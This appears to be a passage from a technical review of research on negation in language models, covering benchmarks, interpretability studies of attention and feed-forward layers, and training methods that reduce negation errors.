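The wording of a negation can matter more than its presence. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 prompts about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". One premise is "Savir must be at the party." The plain question is "Is it correct that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?", and the answer is "yes". The negated versions begin with "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it not correct that", and the researchers count "no" as the right answer to both.

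On average, models answered 52.3 percent of questions correctly when the negation was a prefix ("incorrect" or "invalid") and 33.6 percent when it was a separate word ("not correct" or "not valid"). The table gives some individual results.

| Model | Correct with prefix | Correct with "not" | "Yes" answers with prefix | "Yes" answers with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
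| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 18.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 54.7% | 59.1% | 31.1% | 17.1% |

Scores of 14 to 21 percent on yes-or-no questions are too low to come from guessing. Sonnet 4.6 got about 90 percent of the plain questions right. If it had answered every "not" question as if the "not" were missing, it would have scored about 10 percent, not far from its actual 17.5 percent. The same calculation for Opus 4.7 gives about 11 percent; its actual score was 20.8 percent.

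English speakers respond to such questions in much the same way, so this may not be the severe under-reaction it appears to be. Someone who asks "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" usually thinks he will and expects a "yes". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this reading and used the prefix as an unambiguous comparison. The gap therefore can't show whether the models missed the "not" or understood the question as most people would. "Does it not follow that", also a common way to invite agreement, had the lowest accuracy of the five original negated forms, at 29.2 percent. But models reached 56.5 percent on "Is it not probable that", which a listener could also take as inviting agreement, so the ambiguity may not explain everything.

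Some of the benchmark's answers are also doubtful. "Savir might be at the party" doesn't imply that he probably will be, so the benchmark counts "yes" as correct for "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" But the premise leaves open whether he probably will be. Such items help explain why even strong models did badly on negated questions about invalid inferences, where Opus 4.7 scored 24.8 percent. They can't explain the gap between the prefix and "not", since both have the same answers counted as correct.

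Many of the errors have nothing to do with negation, because most models leaned towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Hasan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy separately on questions with the answer "yes" and questions with the answer "no", and kept the lower figure. Only 9 of the 29 models exceeded 50 percent on this measure, and only 10 did when the negated questions were left out. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the results reflect immediate answers.

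### Negated moral proposals

Hasan and colleagues also repeat a claim from Elkins and Chun's *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) that open-source models endorse prohibited actions 77 percent of the time under simple negation and 100 percent under compound negation. These figures mean much less than this summary suggests.

Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter and has a chance to rob a store. The model had to agree or disagree with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Both are proposals about what a third person should do, and the researchers say they did not test whether models obey prohibitions.

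They counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action. The 77 percent is the share of cases in which four small open models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, disagreed with the negated proposal. Turning the figures back into rates of agreement makes the pattern easier to see:

| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
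| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

A model with a settled view would agree with one proposal and reject the other, so its rates of agreement with the two should add up to about 100 percent. The small models had equally low rates for both. Elkins and Chun interpret a sum far below 100 percent as blindness to negation and a sum above 100 percent as changing the answer too readily. But a habit of answering "disagree" would also produce a low sum, and many of the models that Hasan and colleagues tested were biased towards "no".

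The 100 percent result comes from a longer wording, "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store," which changes more than the negation. Someone could reject it simply because it says not to save the daughter, and Elkins and Chun warn against attributing the result to negation alone.

Human coding weakens both figures further. Two people read 198 responses, including the models' explanations, and found that 38 percent of the answers counted as endorsements were not endorsements. Most of these came with an explanation opposing the action. By their coding, support for the action across all the models was 34 percent with "should" and 26 percent with "should not". *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), an audit with similar wordings, reports 80 and 97 percent for open-source models, again counting disagreement as endorsement.

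Elkins and Chun also misread one of their results. In a dilemma about a soldier ordered to fire on a building, the small models endorsed firing 100 percent of the time with both "should" and "should not". On the scale used, this means the models always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that he should not. These answers are consistent, but Elkins and Chun write that the models ignored the negation.

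The audit shows that some models' answers depend on the wording, but it is poor evidence of under-reaction in particular. Its most useful result for other negation tests concerns reasoning. Across four wordings, the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates was 47 points for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 20 points with it. The margins of error overlap and this is only one pair of models, but the drop is large enough to make leaving out the reasoning settings a serious omission in Yoon and colleagues' study.

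### Which part of the sentence is negative?

A model that reacts to "not" may still be wrong about what the word negates. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) divides interpreting negation into two tasks, finding the negation word and finding the part of the sentence it affects.

So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-NUBench*, built a multiple-choice test around this distinction. The model reads a sentence and has to choose its negation from four options. Take "She stayed inside because it was raining", one of their illustrations. The options for a sentence like this would be of the following kinds (the first, third and fourth wordings are invented here):

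- standard negation, which denies the main claim: "She did not stay inside because it was raining";
- local negation, which denies only a subordinate part: "She stayed inside because it was not raining";
- contradiction, which can't be true together with the original but is not simply its denial: "She went out because it was raining";
- paraphrase, which keeps the meaning: "She stayed indoors because of the rain".

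Each wrong choice corresponds to a different failure. Choosing the paraphrase is under-reaction, since it keeps the meaning that should have been reversed. Choosing the local negation, which has a "not" in the wrong clause, shows confusion about what is negated. Choosing the contradiction confuses the denial of a claim with an incompatible alternative, as if "born in Italy" were the negation of "born in France". According to Elkins and Chun's summary, models often fail to tell true negation from these lookalikes.

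Sentences with several claims make the test stricter than everyday usage. So and colleagues follow formal logic, in which

- the negation of "P and Q" is "not P or not Q".

The sentence "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" is false if either half is false. The benchmark nevertheless treats "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting" as a local negation, and therefore a wrong choice, because it affirms the first half. Many people asked to "negate the sentence" would probably deny both halves, which is not the logical negation either. An error on such an item may therefore come from a different reading of the instruction, or from trouble with "and" and "or", rather than from a failure to understand "not".

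Jung, So and colleagues found in *Thunder-KoNUBench* that language models also perform worse under negation in Korean. They built a benchmark in which each kind of negation occurs about as often as it does in real Korean text, so that a model can't score well by handling only the simplest kind, and tested 47 models on it.

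## What negation does inside a language model

A model that answers "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" may not have taken the "not" into account, or it may have done so and still rated "Madrid" the most likely answer. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers examine the numbers the model computes before answering, and change some of them to see how that affects the answer.

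### Layers, attention and scores

A Transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. It then updates these vectors in a series of layers (32 in Llama 3.1-8B), each of which has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. It has many separate heads, each of which divides its attention among the tokens. For example, one head might put 36 percent of its attention on "Spain". The feed-forward part then updates each token's vector separately, using thousands of small units called neurons.

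Both parts add something to the vector and leave what was there in place. At the last word of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, the result is a sum:

- final vector = starting vector + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs.

The model converts this final vector into logits, which are scores for the possible next words. One layer can therefore raise the score of "frog" while another lowers it, and the answer depends on the total.

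### From "not" to "dog"

Zhou and colleagues followed "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ..." and similar prompts through Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. When Llama handles the negation correctly, the computation runs roughly like this:

1. In the first few layers, attention copies information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple statistical classifier can tell almost perfectly from the vector there whether the prompt contained "not".
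2. Around layer 14, attention copies a representation of "not an amphibian" to the last word of the prompt.
3. Between about layers 17 and 25, feed-forward parts use this to raise the scores of suitable answers, such as "dog".

The evidence for the first step is weaker than it sounds. The matching positive prompts have "indeed" where the negated ones have "not", so the classifier only had to tell which of these two words was in the earlier text. Its success shows that the information has arrived, but not that the model treats it as a negation. In *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, Tariq, Cong and colleagues offer better evidence of a general representation of negation. They found a small set of features at layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B that respond to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-" alike. Changing these features could reverse the model's logical conclusions. The prompts used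 made-up words, so the model couldn't rely on facts about real things learned in training.

The second step has stronger support because Zhou and colleagues intervened in it. They disabled attention in a few layers at a time, and accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when those layers were around layer 14. Replacing attention outputs with those from the matching "indeed" prompt pointed to the same layers.

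It is harder to tell what the attention in these layers contributes. Under the construction hypothesis, the model builds a representation of "not Y" that directly promotes answers, such as solids and liquids for "not a gas". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model starts with everything of the right general kind and lowers the scores of those with property Y.

To compare the two, the researchers converted each attention output from layers 10 to 18 into word scores as if it were the final vector, a technique called the logit lens. They then used a language model, gpt-oss-120b, to find relevant words. Among the ten highest-scoring words in each layer, it found at least one related to "not Y" for more than 80 percent of the prompts, such as "solid" for "not a gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Among the lowest-scoring words, it found some related to Y for more than 30 percent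 of the prompts. Both counts peaked at layer 14. The researchers concluded that models do both, but mainly construct.

The true difference is probably smaller than the gap between 80 and 30 percent. "Not in Asia" covers every other continent, so many more words can count as evidence for "not Y" than for Y. Each prompt also had 90 chances to produce a match (nine layers with ten words each), and under the instructions given to gpt-oss-120b, "Remaining" counted as evidence of "not biodegradable". The study doesn't report a count for the "indeed" prompts, where such words should be rare. That count would have shown how many matches were accidental.

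The evidence for the third step is thin. The researchers inspected features of the feed-forward parts by hand for about 20 prompts, and in 8 of those prompts they found interpretable features that promoted an answer. Some of these features fit the construction hypothesis well. For example, on a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, one feature raised the scores of "Windows" and ".exe".

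### Why the answer can still be "frog"

Zhou and colleagues tested their 648 pairs of prompts on six open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each, none of them instruction-tuned. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the correct answer scored higher than the wrong one, before and after the researchers disabled some of the later attention. It also shows each model's sensitivity to negation.

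| Model | Positive prompts | Negated prompts | Sensitivity | Negated prompts, later attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral 0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Llama can have a sensitivity of 97.4 percent but an accuracy of 50.5 percent on negated prompts because each layer's contribution to a word's score is added to the others. If "frog" leads "dog" by 5 points after the "indeed" prompt, and the layers that process "not" reduce that lead by 4 points, the negation has changed the scores but "frog" still scores 1 point higher.

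The choice of "dog" as the right answer made little difference. When the researchers averaged the scores of several right and several wrong answers, accuracy on negated prompts rose by 4 to 8 points and sensitivity stayed above 97 percent.

The last column of the table suggests that attention in the later layers favours the wrong answers on negated prompts. From a chosen layer onward, the researchers restricted attention to the current token and the first one, a marker with no meaning of its own. Attention could then no longer bring in information from "amphibian" or any other word, while the feed-forward parts kept working. With this restriction from layer 17 to the end, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent. This is evidence against another explanation for the high sensitivity and the accuracy of about 50 percent, which is that "not" cancels the lead of "frog"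 and leaves the model guessing. If that were the case, restricting the later attention should not have raised accuracy.

The restriction is fairly mild, because Llama's heads already directed 79.5 percent of their attention from the last word to those two tokens. It also left accuracy on positive prompts almost unchanged, so it didn't simply make the model favour "dog" everywhere. Discarding the later layers entirely, including their feed-forward parts, helped Llama much less, with a best score of 53.6 percent. That fits the idea that later feed-forward parts are needed to turn "not an amphibian" into an answer.

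Zhou and colleagues call the heads responsible "shortcut attention heads". They chose the best layer for each model using the same prompts they report scores on, which probably inflates the results slightly. This matters more for the two Qwen models, which gained about 8 points, than for Llama, which gained 17. The improved Llama still got nearly a third of the negated prompts wrong, so the shortcut in later attention explains only part of the problem.

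### When the shortcut appears in training

To find out when the bias arises, Zhou and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of pre-training. Accuracy on negated prompts first fell steeply, then recovered and levelled off. The model was already sensitive to negation at an early stage. Since an untrained model would score about 50 percent by chance, the steep early fall suggests that OLMo 2 learned to prefer the wrong answers before it learned to give "not" enough weight.

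This is good evidence that the bias comes from pre-training, but it gives little indication of which texts cause it. The researchers suggest that shortcut heads respond to co-occurrence, meaning that "frog" scores well because it often appears near "amphibian". They didn't count how often such words occur together in the training text, or train a model on altered text. The checkpoint results also show only accuracy, not whether the same heads were active throughout. The link to co-occurrence is therefore a plausible guess, with much less evidence for it than for the link between a planted quotation mark and the "entailment" label in Du and colleagues' experiment. OLMo 2's training text is public, so researchers could check whether the model makes more mistakes on pairs of words that occur together more often.

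### Less "Madrid", more "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues examined the internals of models answering questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" Their main analysis covers Gemma 3-12B (48 layers), with checks on Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. They began with cases where the model correctly switched to another answer.

First they traced how the negation reaches the end of the prompt. They replaced the information passing from one group of words to another with the corresponding information from the plain question, and measured how much of the negation's effect on the odds this undid. Replacing what passed directly from "not" to the last word of the prompt undid at most 1.3 percent of the effect. Replacing what passed from "not" to words like "the capital of" undid up to 15.1 percent, in layers 8 to 11, and replacing what passed from those words to the last word undid up to 21.9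 percent, in layers 22 to 25. So the negation seems to reach the last word mainly through other words.

Inside a language model, negation changes the internal vector in much the same direction whatever the question is about. At layer 22, the average similarity between the change for one question and the mean change was 0.853, where 1 means the same direction. Subtracting this mean change at the last word returned Gemma 3-12B to its original answer in up to 48.6 percent of cases.

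The later layers then respond in several ways:

- Some heads pay less attention to "Spain", so they retrieve "Madrid" less strongly.
- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of" and support cities in general, which explains why a changed answer is nearly always of the right type.
- Some feed-forward neurons favour a particular city, such as "Paris".

To test whether these parts matter, the researchers replaced the values of some of them with their values from the plain question. Doing this for five heads undid 21.4 percent of the negation's effect, compared with 2.1 percent for random heads in the same layers. Doing it for 256 neurons undid 24.7 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for random neurons. Replacing both sets together undid 35.2 percent. The chosen parts clearly contribute, but much of the effect must come from other parts.

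The neurons tend to favour the same candidates within a category, whatever the original answer was. Gemma seems to weaken its original answer and move towards a default one, rather than use its knowledge of the capital to rule Madrid out. If the default is the answer it should avoid, one effect weakens that answer while the other strengthens it. This fits the finding that models repeat the answers they favour especially often.

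### What goes wrong when the model repeats itself

When the model failed, Yoon and colleagues found the same changes in a weaker form. Their clearest example is one head in layer 31 of Gemma 3-12B. They measured its attention to the "answer tokens", the words from which the model retrieves its answer, such as "Spain" when the answer is "Madrid". This attention fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent when the model successfully changed its answer, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent when the model repeated it.

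For 150 questions, Gemma succeeded with some forms of negation and failed with others. The head's attention on these questions was still 16.2 percent in the failures and 8.5 percent in the successes, so harder questions in the failure group can't explain the difference.

However, the head reflects the negation's effect more than it causes it. Restoring what the head normally retrieves from the answer tokens undid only 0.8 percent of that effect. The researchers therefore altered larger groups of components in cases where the model had repeated its answer. They removed what five heads retrieved from the answer tokens, doubled the change that negation had caused in 256 neurons, or did both. The table shows how often each model still gave its original answer, compared with 100 percent before these interventions.

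| Model | Heads | Neurons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 84.2 | 75.8 | 66.7 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 94.9 | 58.6 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 97.2 | 63.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.7 | 60.0 | 54.3 |

In three of the four models, nearly all of the improvement came from the neurons. The same interventions on random components had much less effect, so the results support the view that the correction exists but is too weak. The researchers counted only whether the original answer disappeared, so the results don't show that the new answers were good. In a related test on successful cases, doubling the change in the neurons mainly suppressed answers, making the original far less likely but also cutting the alternative's probability to about a third of its previous level.

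Models repeat themselves more when they are confident, but the reason is still unknown. Yoon and colleagues found no clear support for one natural explanation, that the selected heads retrieve "Madrid" more strongly in those cases. They measured how much the heads' retrieval supported the original answer to the plain question. This support was not clearly stronger for the failures in any of the four models, and it was weaker in Gemma 3-4B.

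### Construction or suppression?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that building a representation of "not Y" matters more than suppressing Y, while Yoon and colleagues describe the model as suppressing Y and favouring a substitute. In both accounts, "not" first affects the words it applies to, and the result then reaches the end of the prompt in the model's middle layers. Both find feed-forward parts that promote alternatives.

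Part of the disagreement is about what "suppression" means. Zhou and colleagues looked for attention outputs that push down words related to Y, such as "Europeans" when Y is "Europe". Yoon and colleagues looked at whether the model weakens its support for the original answer. A head that stops attending to "Spain" no longer pushes "Madrid" up, but it doesn't push any word down either, so the count of low-scoring words would miss this kind of suppression.

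The prompts probably matter as well. "Not a gas" has an obvious counterpart in "solid", a contrast the model may have seen many times in training. "Not the capital of Spain" has no such counterpart, so the model can do little except drop Madrid and pick another city. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, which also used factual prompts, supports this explanation. It found that negation first joins the information about the relation and later reduces attention to the subject. But it studied Gemma 3 and Qwen3, close relatives of models that Yoon and colleagues used, so the similarity of the models could also explain why the two studies agree.

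Model family can't be the whole explanation, because both teams studied Llama 3.1-8B. But one used the base model and the other the instruction-tuned version, and the second team's evidence is weaker for Llama than for Gemma. At layer 24, subtracting the mean change raised the rate of original answers from 4.6 to 41.8 percent in Gemma 3-12B but left it at about 20 percent in Llama. Layer 24 may be too late to subtract the change in Llama, since the effect on Llama's odds was largest at layer 13.

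The prompts and the two meanings of "suppression" seem the most likely reasons for the difference. To settle this, someone would have to apply both sets of methods to the same prompts and model.

Zhou and colleagues attribute failures to a competing shortcut, whereas Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak. Because the scores are added together, a strong shortcut and a weak correction can produce the same wrong answer, and both can contribute at once. The large gain from disabling later attention is also consistent with the small gain from removing what five heads retrieve, because the first intervention disabled every head in the last 16 of Llama's layers.

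### Instructions not to use a word

Studies of a related task suggest that attention and feed-forward parts do not have fixed roles. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The model used the word in 5 percent of samples when the word was initially unlikely, and in 44 percent when it was initially very likely. This resembles the link between confidence and repeated answers.

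The forbidden word gained its lead in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In those layers, the feed-forward parts pushed towards the word and attention pushed against it. When the model failed, the feed-forward push was stronger and the attention push was weaker. Disabling attention in the same six layers gave Zhou and colleagues their best result for the base version of Qwen2.5, so later attention seems to have favoured the wrong answer in their study and opposed it in the other. The task, the instruction tuning or the way of measuring could explain the difference, but these results don't support a general rule that later attention causes negation failures. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) describes another pattern, in which early layers suppress a forbidden word and a few heads in the middle layers amplify it.

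Rana also shows why researchers should examine successes as well as failures. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90 percent of failures, but it also did so in 93 percent of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures.

Lowering a word's score doesn't remove the concept from the model, either. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, trained small classifiers to detect a concept from the vectors inside Llama 3.1-8B. The classifiers could still detect the concept when the model followed an instruction to avoid it. Averaged over the whole prompt, the signal was almost as strong as when the prompt simply mentioned the concept, but that average includes the forbidden word itself. At the last token, the signal peaked in the first few layers and then faded, whereas it stayed strong when the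 prompt simply mentioned the concept. This suggests that the model weakens the concept where it makes its prediction. The researchers point out that avoiding a concept and negating a statement are different operations, so the result is only indirect evidence about "not".

### Results that depend on the test sentences

Some findings about internal parts don't carry over from one set of sentences to another. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, studied GPT-2 Small, an early model with 12 layers, using 12,000 pairs of template sentences. They traced its response to negation mainly to a few heads in layers 4 to 6. For a target word t, an affirmative beginning a and a negated beginning n, they measured

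- negation effect score = log P(t | a) − log P(t | n).

Al Mofael and colleagues count a negative score as correct and a positive one as a failure. Switching off the selected heads raised the score on their own sentences but slightly lowered it on 360 pairs from another dataset. They attribute the reversal to differences between template sentences and natural text. It may also be that the sign of the score doesn't always mean what they assume. If a is "A bird can", n is "A bird cannot" and t is "fly", a model that processes "cannot" correctly should give "fly" a lower probability after n than after a. Its score would then be positive, which they would count as a failure.

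GPT-2 Small may also be too weak for this purpose. Tariq and colleagues found that it did little better than chance on artificial logic problems and relied on which words were present. The attention heads that affect its response to "not" may therefore have little to do with logic.

### What this says about fine-tuned classifiers

Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues studied the fine-tuned classifiers that produced most of the older results, such as BERT models for sentiment or NLI. Those models output a label instead of a next word, and fine-tuning may have changed how they use "not". BERT also reads in both directions, so a "not" can affect the vectors of the words before it. Most importantly, both studies look only at under-reaction to negation. Their prompts always require a different answer after the negation, so they can't show what happens when a model treats "nobody"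 as a sign of contradiction.

The closest evidence on that point concerns actors' names rather than negation words. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) examined a text classifier that used these names as a shortcut to the label. It found a few attention heads in late layers, which it called "label heads", that paid more attention to those names than to random ones and directly shifted the label's score. The first feed-forward layer supplied these heads with information about the names. Negation words that occur mostly under one label in the fine-tuning data could work through similar heads, and a researcher could test this by replacing the names with "nobody".

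Classifiers can also learn to do more than spot words. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced MoNLI, the dataset on which InstructGPT later did badly. To label its items, a model has to work out which of two words is more general and reverse the inference if the sentence is negated. Geiger et al. fine-tuned BERT on MoNLI, then changed its internal vectors to see whether its answers would change as this procedure predicts. They concluded that BERT had at least partly learned the procedure. Models trained only on general NLI data failed systematically on the negated items, so how a classifier handles "not" seems to depend heavily on whether its training examples require it to use the word.

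## Training and data changes that reduce the failures

Retraining a model on negated text nearly always raises its score on the test that exposed the problem. The gain matters much less if it disappears when the negation takes another form, or if the model gets worse at ordinary text. Researchers have tried changing the training examples, the pre-training, the weight given to cues in training, the input at inference time, and the model's preference for the answer that a negation rules out.

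### Adding negated examples

To reduce the failures, Naik and colleagues copied every MultiNLI training pair, added "and false is not true" to the end of the copy's hypothesis, and retrained two of their models on the doubled data. They also tested the retrained models on "green is not red", a clause that was not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the matched set.

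| Test | BiLSTM, before | BiLSTM, after | Nie–Bansal, before | Nie–Bansal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 70.2 | 70.1 | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| "false is not true" | 51.4 | 68.9 | 39.5 | 49.3 |
| "green is not red" | – | 49.0 | – | 49.9 |

After retraining, the BiLSTM recovered almost completely on the clause used in training, without losing ordinary accuracy. Each training pair appeared once with the clause and once without it, under the same label, so the clause did not predict the label and the model could reduce its errors by ignoring it. On a second clause, "green is not red", the BiLSTM scored 49.0 percent, slightly less than it had scored on the first clause before retraining. It would have done better if it had learned to disregard irrelevant true statements, or even just to discount a "not" near the end of a hypothesis, so it had apparently learned to ignore one phrase.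 Retraining could still have helped slightly on the second clause, because there is no earlier score for comparison.

The Nie–Bansal system lost 7.6 points on ordinary pairs and still scored below 50 percent on both clauses. Liu and colleagues avoided such a loss with ESIM by using only 100 examples, but those examples also shared a single ending. *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases* tests more broadly by adding samples for other words common in contradictions. However, it used the mismatched half of the original stress tests to choose its models' settings, so a good score on "false is not true" could partly reflect that choice.

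Tao and Kamata used label-changing examples instead. They put "not" before the opinion word in 1,765 short film reviews, reversed the labels, and trained BERT for one more pass through the enlarged dataset. They did this to both positive and negative reviews, so "not" appeared under both labels and couldn't become a simple cue for either. Accuracy on negated test sentences rose from 76.0 to 99.75 percent. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 92.9 to 91.7 percent, or 10 fewer correct out of 872. The extra pass alone could have caused this small drop, but Tao and Kamata didn't check by training a comparison model for the same time without the negated examples.

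The near-perfect score is weak evidence about other kinds of negation, because the same rule produced the training and test sentences. It always put "not" directly before one of the same 22 opinion words. Tao and Kamata kept the test sentences out of the added examples, but SST-2's training data contains many overlapping fragments of the same reviews. A test fragment such as "if good-hearted" could therefore closely resemble one of the negated training examples. They leave more complex negation to future work, and sentences like CheckList's "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" would be a much harder test.

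### Teaching negation before the task

Training on a task's own negated examples can teach a model a rule that works only for that task. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* instead continues the pre-training of BERT and RoBERTa on two exercises that need no human labels. Take two consecutive sentences, "The computer screen stayed blank" and "It didn't display any images":

- In next sentence polarity prediction, the model reads only the first sentence and predicts whether the next one contains a negation.
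- In next sentence prediction, the model reads both sentences and decides whether the second is the real continuation. The false continuation is the same sentence with its polarity reversed: "It displayed some images."

A program built the exercises from Wikipedia, adding a negation to affirmative sentences and removing it from negated ones. It did both equally often, so a "not" in the second sentence doesn't reveal whether the continuation is false, as it would have if the program had only added negations. Niven and Kao's balanced argument test made the word uninformative in much the same way. The program reversed the polarity correctly in 96 of the 100 sentences that the researchers checked. They also tried GPT-4 and Llama 2, but those models kept changing other words in ways that preserved the original meaning.

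The main test was CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions about passages that contain negations. Crowdworkers rewrote each passage in three ways: paraphrasing the negated sentence, changing which part of it the negation affected, and removing the negation. A model that handles negation should answer a question correctly for all four versions. The table shows results for next sentence prediction, which was usually the better of the two exercises.

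| Model | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | All four versions right, before | All four versions right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4 | 47.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| BERT-large | 48.5 | 51.9 | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2 | 57.3 | 2.4 | 17.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.9 | 68.0 | 29.6 | 34.0 |

Across both exercises and their combination, accuracy rose by 1.8 to 9.1 points. RoBERTa-base improved most on the passages without the negation, from 44.1 to 59.6 percent. One would expect this if the model had previously given the same answer with and without the negation and had now begun to distinguish the two. But even the best models in the table answered all four versions correctly only about a third of the time.

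Some evidence suggests that the training carries over to other forms of negation. The program added and removed only "not", "n't" and "never", whereas CondaQA contains over 200 negation words and phrases, including "refuse" and "a lack of". However, every model was also fine-tuned on CondaQA before the test, so it could have learned the other forms there. Separate scores for the negations missing from the exercises would show whether the training carries over.

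The gains on the NLI pairs to which Hossain and colleagues had added "not" varied by dataset. BERT-base's accuracy rose from 52.7 to 74.5 percent on the RTE pairs, but only from 44.8 to 47.4 on SNLI and from 63.5 to 65.0 on MultiNLI. RoBERTa-base gained 20 points on RTE and lost about half a point on each of the other two. Accuracy on the ordinary SNLI and MultiNLI pairs hardly changed for any model.

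"Not" may also be less useful for training than other kinds of negation. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* assembled a corpus with over 200 negation cues and compared the effects of training on different types. Training on negation inside a word, as in "unhappy", produced much larger gains than training on single words such as "not". The cues within each type appear at their natural, uneven frequencies, which the paper suggests may have limited the benefit.

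### Separating negated sentences in embeddings

Search engines often compare text embeddings, and a sentence and its negation usually have similar ones because they share nearly all their words. For *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite about 31,000 sentences in six ways. Four versions negated the sentence, using a negated verb, a word such as "no", a prefix or suffix, or a word of opposite meaning. The other two made it less certain, with "reportedly" for example. They then trained an embedding model called MPNet to put each sentence q close to an uncertain version p⁺ and far from the negated versions p⁻:

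- loss = −log [e^sim(q, p⁺) / (e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σ e^sim(q, p⁻))].

Here "sim" is the similarity of two embeddings, and the sum covers the negated versions. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. The similarity between the first sentence and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85, so the model had not just learned to give a lower similarity to every sentence containing "no".

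NevIR is a search test in which a model has to rank two documents correctly for each of two contrasting queries. MPNet succeeded on 8.1 percent of items before the training and 40.6 percent after it. Random guessing would score 25 percent, but a model that ignores the negation always fails because it ranks the documents the same way for both queries. Another version of MPNet, trained mainly on negated verbs, scored 18.1 percent. The researchers attribute their model's higher score to the variety of negations in their training data, and report that the advantage remained when they used a similar amount of data.

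After this training, MPNet's average over 56 general datasets dropped only from 58.8 to 57.1, but its retrieval score dropped from 43.1 to 35.8, a serious loss for a model that may be used mainly for retrieval. The same material also improved Llama-3-8B's average on four negation tests from 66.9 to 77.2, but lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 75.4 to 67.1 percent. Most of the new mistakes were calculation errors.

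### Weakening the influence of cues

Over-reaction calls for a different approach, because the model already gives the negation word too much weight. Du and colleagues start from the observation that models tend to be overconfident about examples with strong cues. Their method, LTGR, first trains an ordinary model, the teacher, and gives each training example a score b from 0 to 1 for how far the teacher seems to rely on cues. It then softens the teacher's probabilities p for the labels:

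- softened probability of label j = pⱼ^(1−b) / Σ pₖ^(1−b).

Suppose the teacher gives the three NLI labels probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 percent. If b is 0, they stay the same. If b is 0.5, they become about 83, 8 and 8 percent, and if b is 1, each becomes a third. A second model, the student, learns from a mixture of the correct labels (with a weight of 0.2) and these softened probabilities (0.8). Training therefore pushes the student less strongly towards certainty in "contradiction" when the input contains "never".

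Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, intervene on the words themselves. They use integrated gradients to find the three words that most influence a model's prediction, mask them, and train the model to give similar probabilities with and without them:

- loss = classification loss + λ × JSD(probabilities for the original text, probabilities for the masked text).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets the weight given to this difference. Soft masking, the better version of the method, bases the chance of masking an example's words on how confidently a small model can predict the label from those words alone.

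The table shows BERT's accuracy with and without each method. The "hard" pairs come from Gururangan and colleagues, and the balanced FEVER pairs come from Schuster and colleagues. HANS consists of artificial pairs that mainly test whether a model relies on word overlap.

| Test | Without LTGR | With LTGR | Without DBR | With DBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, ordinary | 84.2 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 84.5 |
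| MultiNLI, hard | 75.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| HANS | 52.2 | 58.0 | 62.4 | 68.6 |
| FEVER, ordinary | 85.1 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 86.4 |
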